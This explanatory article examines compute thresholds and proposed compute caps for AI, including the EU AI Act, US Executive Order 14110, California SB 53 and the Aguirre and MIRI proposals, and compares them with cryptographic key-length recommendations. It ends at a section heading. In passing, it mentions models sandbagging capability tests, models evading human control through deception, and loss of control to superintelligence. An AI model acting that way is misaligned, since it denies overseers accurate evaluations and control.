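# Publishing and Revising Recommended Compute Limits for Safe AI Development

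## What compute measures and why it is used to set limits

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In October 2023, a US executive order became the first government measure to attach duties to a particular amount of compute. Other governments have since done the same, and researchers and campaigners have proposed amounts of their own. Most of these amounts are thresholds at which a developer must notify an authority, test a model or publish information about it. Others are ceilings, which their proponents recommend not exceeding because they consider anything larger too dangerous to build.

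Such a ceiling resembles the minimum lengths that cryptographers have long recommended for secret keys to withstand attack. Cryptographers specify the attacker, add a margin, and lengthen the key when computers or methods of attack improve. A recommended compute limit would need the same parts. It would also need a maintainer, a body that publishes the number and is responsible for revising it, and a revision rule, the schedule, formula or event that causes the number to change. A major difference is that a key length guards against outsiders, whereas the developer who has to respect a compute limit also builds the system that the limit guards against.

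### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act also includes "assignment", the storing of a value.

FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number that a chip carries out per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance that a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these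 chip-weeks, and more in practice, because chips seldom run at full speed.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Pre-training is the first and usually largest run, on broad data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

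Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model, counted per task, per second or in total. A single request uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that the total for a service with hundreds of millions of users could be several orders of magnitude greater than the training compute.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a shortcut. To process one token, the computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token,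 and for D tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6ND

The shortcut leaves out the operations that grow with the length of text a model reads at once. These are a small share of the total as long as that length, in tokens, is well below twelve times the model's internal width. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the shortcut.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to estimate its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

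6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

N has to be the number of active parameters here. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure, and would wrongly put the model above the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold.

The same figure can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they reached. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and a law firm's note, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, gives the permitted error as 30%. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The stated result is 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches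 6ND.

For DeepSeek-V3, we can check the two routes against each other. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by those hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is plausible for hardware one generation newer than the A100. Compute figures can also omit parts of a model's development. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000, under 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek's figures exclude the earlier research and trial runs that made the final run possible.

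### What more compute buys

Developers spend this much because the return is unusually predictable. The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. A hundredfold increase lowers it by about 21%. These gains are modest for the money, but the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer can train small models, extrapolate the trend, and predict fairly well the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Researchers call such relationships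 scaling laws.

Scaling laws are laws only in the sense that they fit past data well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope varies with experimental conditions and the loss has a floor. Early conclusions about scaling had to be revised. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, with relatively little additional data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. They used the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher, to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as many tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, performed better. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per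 parameter. Developers now often go well past that ratio on purpose because a small model with long training is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains.

Regulators concerned with safety care about a model's capabilities, meaning its ability to complete concrete tasks, and capabilities follow compute much less neatly than loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10²² FLOP performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers call this emergence. Others object that the jump results from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

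A small calculation shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a task takes twenty steps in a row and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. Even if the model improves gradually at each step, someone who tracks only finished tasks will see a sharp rise from almost no successes. For a dangerous task the finished result is usually what matters, so the objection gives a regulator little reassurance. It does suggest that people could look for warning signs in the individual steps, if they knew which ones to measure.

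The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time, as researchers find better model designs and training methods. This is called algorithmic progress. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute. Effective compute is an attempt to express this progress in units of compute. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over an agreed baseline method.

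If a baseline method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a later method needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, the later method is four times as efficient. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the later method has therefore used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, which is the amount the baseline method would need to produce the same model. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would still treat this run as equal to a 10²⁵ FLOP run with the baseline method.

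A limit written in effective compute would depend on how performance is measured. The factor of four comes from one measure, and another might give two or ten. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure to use or when in a model's life to take it. In 2024 they considered effective compute useful inside companies but advised regulators against using it.

### Why regulators chose compute

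Only a handful of papers had discussed training compute as a regulatory measure when Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the first full case for it. They list six features that make it useful.

- It tracks risk, at least roughly: more compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more potential for harm.
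- It is easy to measure, being a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply from the design of the model or from records of hardware use.
- It is hard to circumvent. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a line also ends up with a weaker model.
- A developer can estimate it before training begins, early enough for precautions such as protecting the model against theft during the run.
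- Outsiders can verify it. A cloud provider can see how much computation a customer has bought without seeing the data or the design.
- It tracks cost, so that a high line falls on rich companies and spares universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ at about $70 million, for the final run alone and at what they call a rather optimistic rental price for chips.

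Limits could instead be based on tests of a model's capabilities, which are more closely related to risk than compute is. But passing such tests can't be a condition for starting a training run, because there is no model to test yet. Tests are also expensive and disputed. A company could choose ones that make its model look safe, or a model could deliberately underperform ("sandbagging").

Compute also has the advantage of being physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Large-scale compute sits in data centres that contain thousands of specialised chips and use a lot of electricity, and a very small number of firms dominate the key steps in making those chips. A government can therefore detect compute, count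 it and deny access to it.

Five of the six features Heim and Koessler list concern convenience and enforcement, and they make a strong case for using compute to set limits. The first feature, that compute tracks risk, matters most to the argument but has the weakest support. It depends on a chain of three imperfect correlations, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They add that it could become cruder if pre-training came to matter less to a finished model's capabilities.

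### Reporting thresholds, safety limits and margins

Compute is a crude measure, and how much that matters depends on how the number is used. A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer must notify, test or disclose. Setting one does not imply that models below it are safe. A safety limit is an amount that the people proposing it recommend not exceeding, because they judge larger runs too dangerous. Both can be written as a power of ten followed by "FLOP", and people regularly confuse them.

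When a reporting threshold is too low, some developers do paperwork for harmless models, and the tests that follow will correct the mistake. A safety limit has no later tests to correct it, so it has to be roughly right before anyone has trained the model. An error either blocks a useful system or allows the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties regulators should attach to it. They want compute to serve as an initial filter, with capability tests deciding most of what a developer must then do. They allow some room for stricter rules where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, but their argument is for reporting thresholds. A ban on building a model is about as heavy as a duty can be, so anyone who proposes a safety limit has to justify much more than they did. *The Role of Compute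 Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions schemes of this kind, in which development stops at an upper tier, with exceptions for an international consortium or for runs with strong evidence of safety.

The proposer first has to add a threat model, a statement of which harm the limit is meant to prevent, who or what could cause it, and with what resources, access and time. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, named three kinds of danger: models that help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. There is no reason why all three should begin at the same amount of compute. The appropriate limit also depends on the details of each danger. For example, five biology graduates with a year and a copy of the model that they can modify freely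 pose a different threat from one person with a weekend and a chatbot that refuses most dangerous questions.

The other addition is a safety margin, the factor between the published limit and the compute at which its publishers estimate that the danger begins. If they put the danger at 10²⁷ FLOP and publish a limit of 10²⁶, the margin is ten. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about that size, even for a reporting threshold, to cover future improvements in post-training. They cite estimates that post-training methods already in use in 2024 were equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute. Gains of that size can quickly use up a margin of ten. If the estimate of 10²⁷ had missed a fivefold gain from post-training, and algorithms then became four times as efficient, the combined factor of twenty would put a run at the limit past the point of danger.

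## The compute limits published so far

No government has yet adopted a safety limit on compute, and the two most specific proposals were published in 2025. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, proposes caps on both training and running a model. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed a draft treaty with a much lower cap on training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

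The last four rows of the table list safety limits. The rows above them list reporting thresholds, although crossing MIRI's threshold of 10²² also requires approval.

| Source | Value | What it counts | What crossing it triggers | Stated reason | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training compute of a general-purpose model | Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | Identifies models on a par with the most advanced | Applies since August 2025 |
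| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training compute | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Interim figure | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²³ operations | Training compute of models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Same reports | Interim figure | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Capacity of a computing cluster with fast networking | Report on the cluster | Interim figure | Revoked January 2025 |
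| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training compute, including later fine-tuning | Transparency reports, incident reports | Covers frontier models; no derivation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training compute | Published safety measures, incident reports | Covers frontier models; no derivation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Training compute; running speed | Report to a regulator | Provides the data for enforcing the caps | Proposal |
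| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | Models of this size have appeared innocuous | Proposal |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | All compute behind a model's output | Ban | Backstop against superintelligence | Proposal |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Running speed | Ban | Same backstop | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Ban | Below the level they expect to be dangerous, with a buffer | Proposal |
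| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP | Post-training, including any training of models that predate the treaty | Ban | Prevents large changes to models already released | Proposal |

### The thresholds in law

If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, EU law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the developer's main duties as assessing systemic risks, mitigating them and reporting serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

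A threshold meant to identify the leading models quickly becomes outdated. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, a sixteenfold rise in two years. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

US Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and set interim thresholds to apply until the department did so. Both integer operations, which work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations counted towards these thresholds. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, was a thousand times lower than for other models. These models are specialised and need far less compute than a general chatbot, so the general threshold would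 not have covered them. The biological threshold is the only figure in the table that applies to one type of danger.

President Trump revoked the order before the department had finalised its own definitions, but some state laws still use the figure of 10²⁶. Under California's SB 53, anyone who trains a model above that amount must publish a transparency report when releasing it and inform the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses 10²⁶ too, and Illinois' SB 315 is a similar measure. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks one day and require further legislation. They used 10²⁶ to decide whom to regulate first, so it shouldn't be read as the point where danger begins.

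### Aguirre's caps

Calls for a worldwide cap on training compute predate both 2025 proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended such a cap in *Taking Control* (2023), along with an international consortium to oversee advanced AI. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed caps on both training compute and how fast a model runs. He left the two numbers open, calling them N and M, but used 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running in a worked example.

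Aguirre based those two figures on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had taken roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train and could match typical people across many intellectual tasks. Aguirre thought this amount might mark the border between human-competitive and superhuman AI. Such a model needed about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does.

Developers then trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2025 Aguirre published caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 100 times the earlier example, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model, 10,000 times the earlier example. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, he supports the training cap only by noting that it exceeded the compute of any AI system trained by then, and he adds that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. If the largest training runs used 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2025 and that figure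 kept doubling every six months, they would reach his cap after about twenty months, towards the end of 2026.

Aguirre does not derive the speed cap, but a footnote in a 2025 edition of the earlier essay may indicate where it came from. In it, he estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, and that a competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To solve the puzzles at human speed, o3 would therefore need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s, the data-centre chip that Nvidia released after the A100. A cluster running at that speed would reach the other cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 116 days, so the two caps correspond to the same installation, used for about four months in one case and continuously in the other.

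Aguirre could set the caps this high because they are meant only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which he says governments must prohibit. He says they must manage powerful general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. A prohibition needs a limit that inspectors can check, such as a compute cap. He concedes that compute is only a rough guide to risk, and that a cap would be unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing serious disruption unless the cap were "quite low".

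For systems below the caps, he would make developers strictly liable for any harm done by AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, the combination he considers most dangerous. Executives would face personal and sometimes criminal liability. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he exempts models from strict liability if their compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. A regulator would have to approve the safety plan for an AI with all three properties before it could be trained. Only models above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s would fall into the top tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

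### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because they fear such systems could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they propose compute limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

They chose the number by looking at existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they set the ban slightly lower, at 10²⁴. They expect AI trained below that amount with the algorithms of the time not to be dangerous, and the gap below DeepSeek-V3 leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They also think it is better to set the limit too low than too high, because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and a limit that is too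 high could end in catastrophe.

"Slightly lower" is true only compared with efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3. Aguirre estimates that the largest training runs of the period used 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their treaty would therefore forbid training on a scale that was already common. They defend this with precedents from arms control, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

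The limit leaves little room for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit at a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute would keep legal runs from matching that model for about a year. This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods. Without that ban, they argue, the limit and the size of the clusters under inspection would have to shrink threefold every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. A sudden advance would be worse. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

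The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training deals with models that people already have. Developers have released many of the large ones for anyone to download. A treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from improving them through further large-scale training. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran as fast as in pre-training. The limit would still allow sixteen times that.

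The lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach it, so nobody would cross it by accident. Above this limit, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Even the small model in the European Commission's example, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, would need this permission.

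Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They kept both 10²⁴ and 10²² in a conference version they presented in 2026.

### Why the two limits differ by a factor of 1,000

A model that one scheme prohibits can fall below another's reporting threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would have prohibited anyone from building it, but the model's training compute is below the reporting threshold in Aguirre's scheme and the thresholds in the EU and California.

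Some of the disagreement is about which existing models to use as a yardstick. Aguirre compared his cap with the largest runs, at up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and went ten times higher. Scher and colleagues compared theirs with DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴, and went three times lower. The two yardsticks are about 33 times apart:

10 × 33 × 3 ≈ 1,000

The limits differ by a factor of 33 because the two sides looked at different models, not because they disagreed about danger. The models were of roughly the same generation, but one side looked at the biggest training runs and the other at a model that performed nearly as well with far less compute. Aguirre also counts the compute used for any other model that helped with the training, so his cap is somewhat stricter than it looks.

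The rest of the gap comes from differences of opinion. Aguirre thinks society can probably manage systems comparable to today's, given decent institutions, and he leaves room for somewhat larger ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities from advancing at all, partly because AI might start to automate its own development and partly because they see no reliable way to tell how close the danger is.

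The MIRI draft also relies more on its training limit than Aguirre's scheme does. It restricts training but doesn't cap the speed at which a finished model runs. If a dangerous model were built, governments would have to control its use as well, which Scher and colleagues say would take much more invasive measures. Their training limit therefore has to be low enough to prevent such a model from being built. In Aguirre's scheme, a dangerous model trained within the cap would still face the speed cap, strict liability and licensing.

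The proposals also differ in how they treat algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain each year, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to a little over six years of progress. Scher and colleagues try to stop this progress by banning the research behind it. Aguirre leaves the research unrestricted and accepts that the cap may have to be lowered. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and admits that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI followed the same trend.

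Comparisons are harder because the same figure can serve different purposes, so anyone quoting one needs to explain what happens when it is exceeded. Under the US executive order, companies had to report a cluster if it reached 10²⁰ operations per second. Aguirre proposes 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a speed that no model may exceed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an "initial ceiling", but in the same sentence the only consequence of crossing it is closer scrutiny.

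### What the entries leave out

None of the entries includes everything others would need to check a recommendation: a threat model, a margin, an expiry date and evidence.

The laws list harms but do not derive their compute thresholds from them. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law does not connect that harm to its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and New York's law does not explain its threshold either. The EU's "systemic risk" is an even broader category. The revoked US order came closest to linking a threshold to a specific harm, because it set a separate one for models trained on biological data, but it did not specify who might misuse such a model or how.

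Aguirre and the MIRI researchers say clearly that they fear permanent loss of control to a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also consider what a cheater could achieve with sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. At a realistic but optimistic speed, these chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This analysis specifies the attacker's computing power and time, as a threat model should. However, it covers only evasion of the ban and doesn't explain how a model trained with a given amount of compute would come to threaten anyone.

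No entry states a safety margin. This matters only for the safety limits, and their margins can't be measured because neither proposal estimates the compute at which the danger begins. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of three below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, but Scher and colleagues do not describe that existing model as catastrophic. Even this buffer has probably gone, because the research ban never took effect. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues give, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP sixteen months earlier, in August 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues call for a substantial margin because capability tests are imprecise, but they do not give its size or a limit to apply it to.

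All of these limits can be revised, but none has an expiry date, so each stays in place unless someone changes it. The Commission may amend the EU threshold, though the law contains no formula for doing so, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027. Aguirre's caps would last until an international agreement lifted them. The MIRI treaty would remain in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

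The evidence is also thin, and it supports the lower limit better. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and none had caused the kind of catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear. This reasonably supports their view that 10²⁴ was below the point of danger with the methods of the time, but it also suggests that the ban would have forbidden many models that turned out to be tolerable. When Aguirre published the 10²⁷ figure, nobody had trained a model that large, so nobody had observed what one could do.

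## How cryptographers publish and revise key-length recommendations

Cryptographers have published key-length recommendations since the 1990s, and these include much of what the compute limits leave out. Besides naming an attacker and adding a margin, cryptographers estimate what an attack would cost and project how that cost will change. They publish each recommended length with an end date and phase it out in stages.

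A key is a secret string of bits (ones and zeros) that scrambles and unscrambles data. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A system has "n bits of security" if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. In a symmetric system, where sender and recipient share one key, n is usually the key's length. Asymmetric systems use a public key to encrypt and a private one to decrypt, and attackers can use mathematical shortcuts that make these keys much weaker than their length suggests. RSA is a widely used asymmetric system. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates a 3,072-bit RSA key at only 128 bits of security.

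### Attackers and budgets

In late 1995, US policy generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys. Many businesses relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government cipher with 56-bit keys. Seven cryptographers and computer scientists set out to show how little protection these keys gave. Their paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), estimated the cost of breaking a key for attackers with six different budgets.

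The calculation is simple. A programmable chip that cost $200 could test 30 million DES keys per second. On average an attacker finds the key after trying half of them, or 2⁵⁵:

2⁵⁵ ÷ (3 × 10⁷ per second) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 38 years

Doubling the number of chips would halve the time. Attackers with enough money to order custom chips could do far better, because a $10 custom chip could test 200 million keys per second. The table gives the fastest option for each attacker.

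| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Spare time on other people's computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
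| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The last column doesn't follow a single standard for how long a key must resist attack. A 60-bit key would last about two days (16 times three hours) against a corporate department with custom chips. A 75-bit key would take the intelligence agency 70 days and about $19 million to break, so the agency could recover only five keys a year.

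Blaze and colleagues then decided that the protection should last 20 years, because encryption systems often stay in use for decades. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price would double every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. That makes 13.3 doublings in 20 years, and offsetting each one takes one more bit of key length. They rounded this up to 14 bits, which brought the total from 75 bits to 89, and recommended at least 90.

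Almost all of the added length therefore allows for faster hardware. Rounding 89 bits up to 90 leaves a factor-of-two margin for mistakes. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a faster method than trying every key. Blaze and colleagues say cryptographers consider that assumption rash. Many cryptographers would make keys at least twice as long as the calculation requires.

### Projecting the cost forward

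A few years later, Lenstra and Verheul (1999), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, complained that it was often hard to tell what such recommendations were based on. They also doubted that an organisation could identify its attackers, let alone measure their power. They started instead from a level of security that businesses had accepted in the past and worked out what would be equally hard to break in later years. Their method has four variables:

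- **Base year.** The US government introduced DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years. Lenstra and Verheul assume that its 56 bits were adequate for commercial use until 1982.
- **Hardware.** The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which costs the defender two-thirds of a bit per year.
- **Budgets.** Attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly in line with the US economy. This costs another tenth of a bit per year.
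- **Better attacks.** For symmetric systems, they assume no substantial progress. For RSA, they assume that better methods halve the work of an attack every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware.

For a symmetric key that has to be adequate in year y, this gives:

n(y) = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

The yearly increase is about 0.77 bits. By 2026, 44 years after the base year, this adds 33.7 bits, for a total of 89.7, which rounds up to 90. RSA keys have to grow much faster, from 417 bits in 1982 to 2,236 in 2026, partly because attack methods improve along with the machines.

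Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate. In *Key Lengths* (2004), Lenstra dropped the assumption that budgets grow, which lowered the figure for 2026 to about 85 bits and kept 80-bit keys adequate until 2018 instead of 2013. A reader who thinks DES was still adequate in 1990 can subtract another five bits.

We can check the assumption that the cost of a hardware attack halves every 18 months against estimates for breaking DES. Lenstra measures this cost in dollar-days, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it needs. A 1980 estimate put the attack at two days on a $50 million machine, or 100 million dollar-days. At that rate of halving, the cost would fall to about 250,000 dollar-days by 1993. A 1993 design needed about 150,000, so the prediction was off by less than a factor of two after 13 years.

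Better attacks are harder to forecast. Lenstra suggests that Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling because it influences hardware development. Nothing similar controls the pace of cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. He assumes cryptanalysis will keep advancing at its past rate because he sees no reason to expect big changes in the research community. Lenstra and Verheul admit that a single bright idea could make a system much less secure than expected. Algorithmic progress creates the same difficulty for a compute limit.

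### End dates and the life of the data

Several organizations publish recommended key lengths. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, compare methods from academics and from American, French and German agencies. They warn that the lengths are meant to resist only mathematical attacks and don't account for problems such as faulty hardware.

NIST's guidance, Special Publication 800-57, ties each level of security to a period of years. Giry (2020) summarises that year's edition, which allowed federal agencies to use 80-bit security only to process data already protected at that level. For new data, agencies needed at least 112 bits until 2030 and at least 128 bits after that.

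If data must stay secret for years after encryption, an agency has to stop encrypting it with an algorithm well before the algorithm's end date. In Barker and Barker's example, an algorithm's security lifetime ends on 31 December 2050, so an agency should stop using it at the end of 2040 to encrypt data that must stay secret for ten years. By the same reasoning, under the 2020 edition, agencies had only until the end of that year to encrypt ten-year secrets with 112 bits of security. Anyone setting a compute limit faces a similar problem, because people can keep improving a released AI model for years after its developer finishes training it.

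Barker and Barker's draft will replace the 2020 edition. It moves the dates to a separate document, SP 800-131A, which should let NIST change a date without reconsidering its strength estimates. Barker and Barker also warn that a lifetime can end earlier than agencies planned if someone discovers a weakness or if attackers gain far more computing power than expected.

The draft also questions whether one number can describe every type of system. Advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers affect some types far more than others. NIST now also sorts systems into five categories by comparing them with a reference problem. A category 1 system must be at least as hard to break as a 128-bit key for AES, the cipher that succeeded DES.

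### When an attack suddenly improves

The published strength of the hash function SHA-1, for example, turned out to be wrong. A hash function condenses a document of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 160 bits long for SHA-1. A digital signature is computed from the fingerprint, so a forger who finds a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint can get someone to sign the first and then attach the signature to the second. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, so SHA-1 should have offered 80 bits of security for signatures.

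Cryptanalysts found faster methods, and by 2020, according to Giry's summary, they had shown that the true figure was below 80 bits, though how far below remained "a subject of speculation". A projection based on hardware can't predict a loss like this. In Lenstra's formula, each bit adds 18 months of expected protection, so a sudden thousandfold speedup in an attack removes 15 years.

NIST is withdrawing SHA-1 in stages. Under the 2025 draft, agencies may not create new signatures with it, but they may check old ones if they accept the risk. The draft still lists SHA-1 at 128 bits of security for uses where finding two documents with the same hash doesn't help an attacker, such as confirming that a message has not changed. It classes these uses as "deprecated" through 2030, meaning that agencies may continue them if they accept the risk. After 2030, agencies may no longer use SHA-1 to protect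 new data.

### Retiring algorithms before the attack exists

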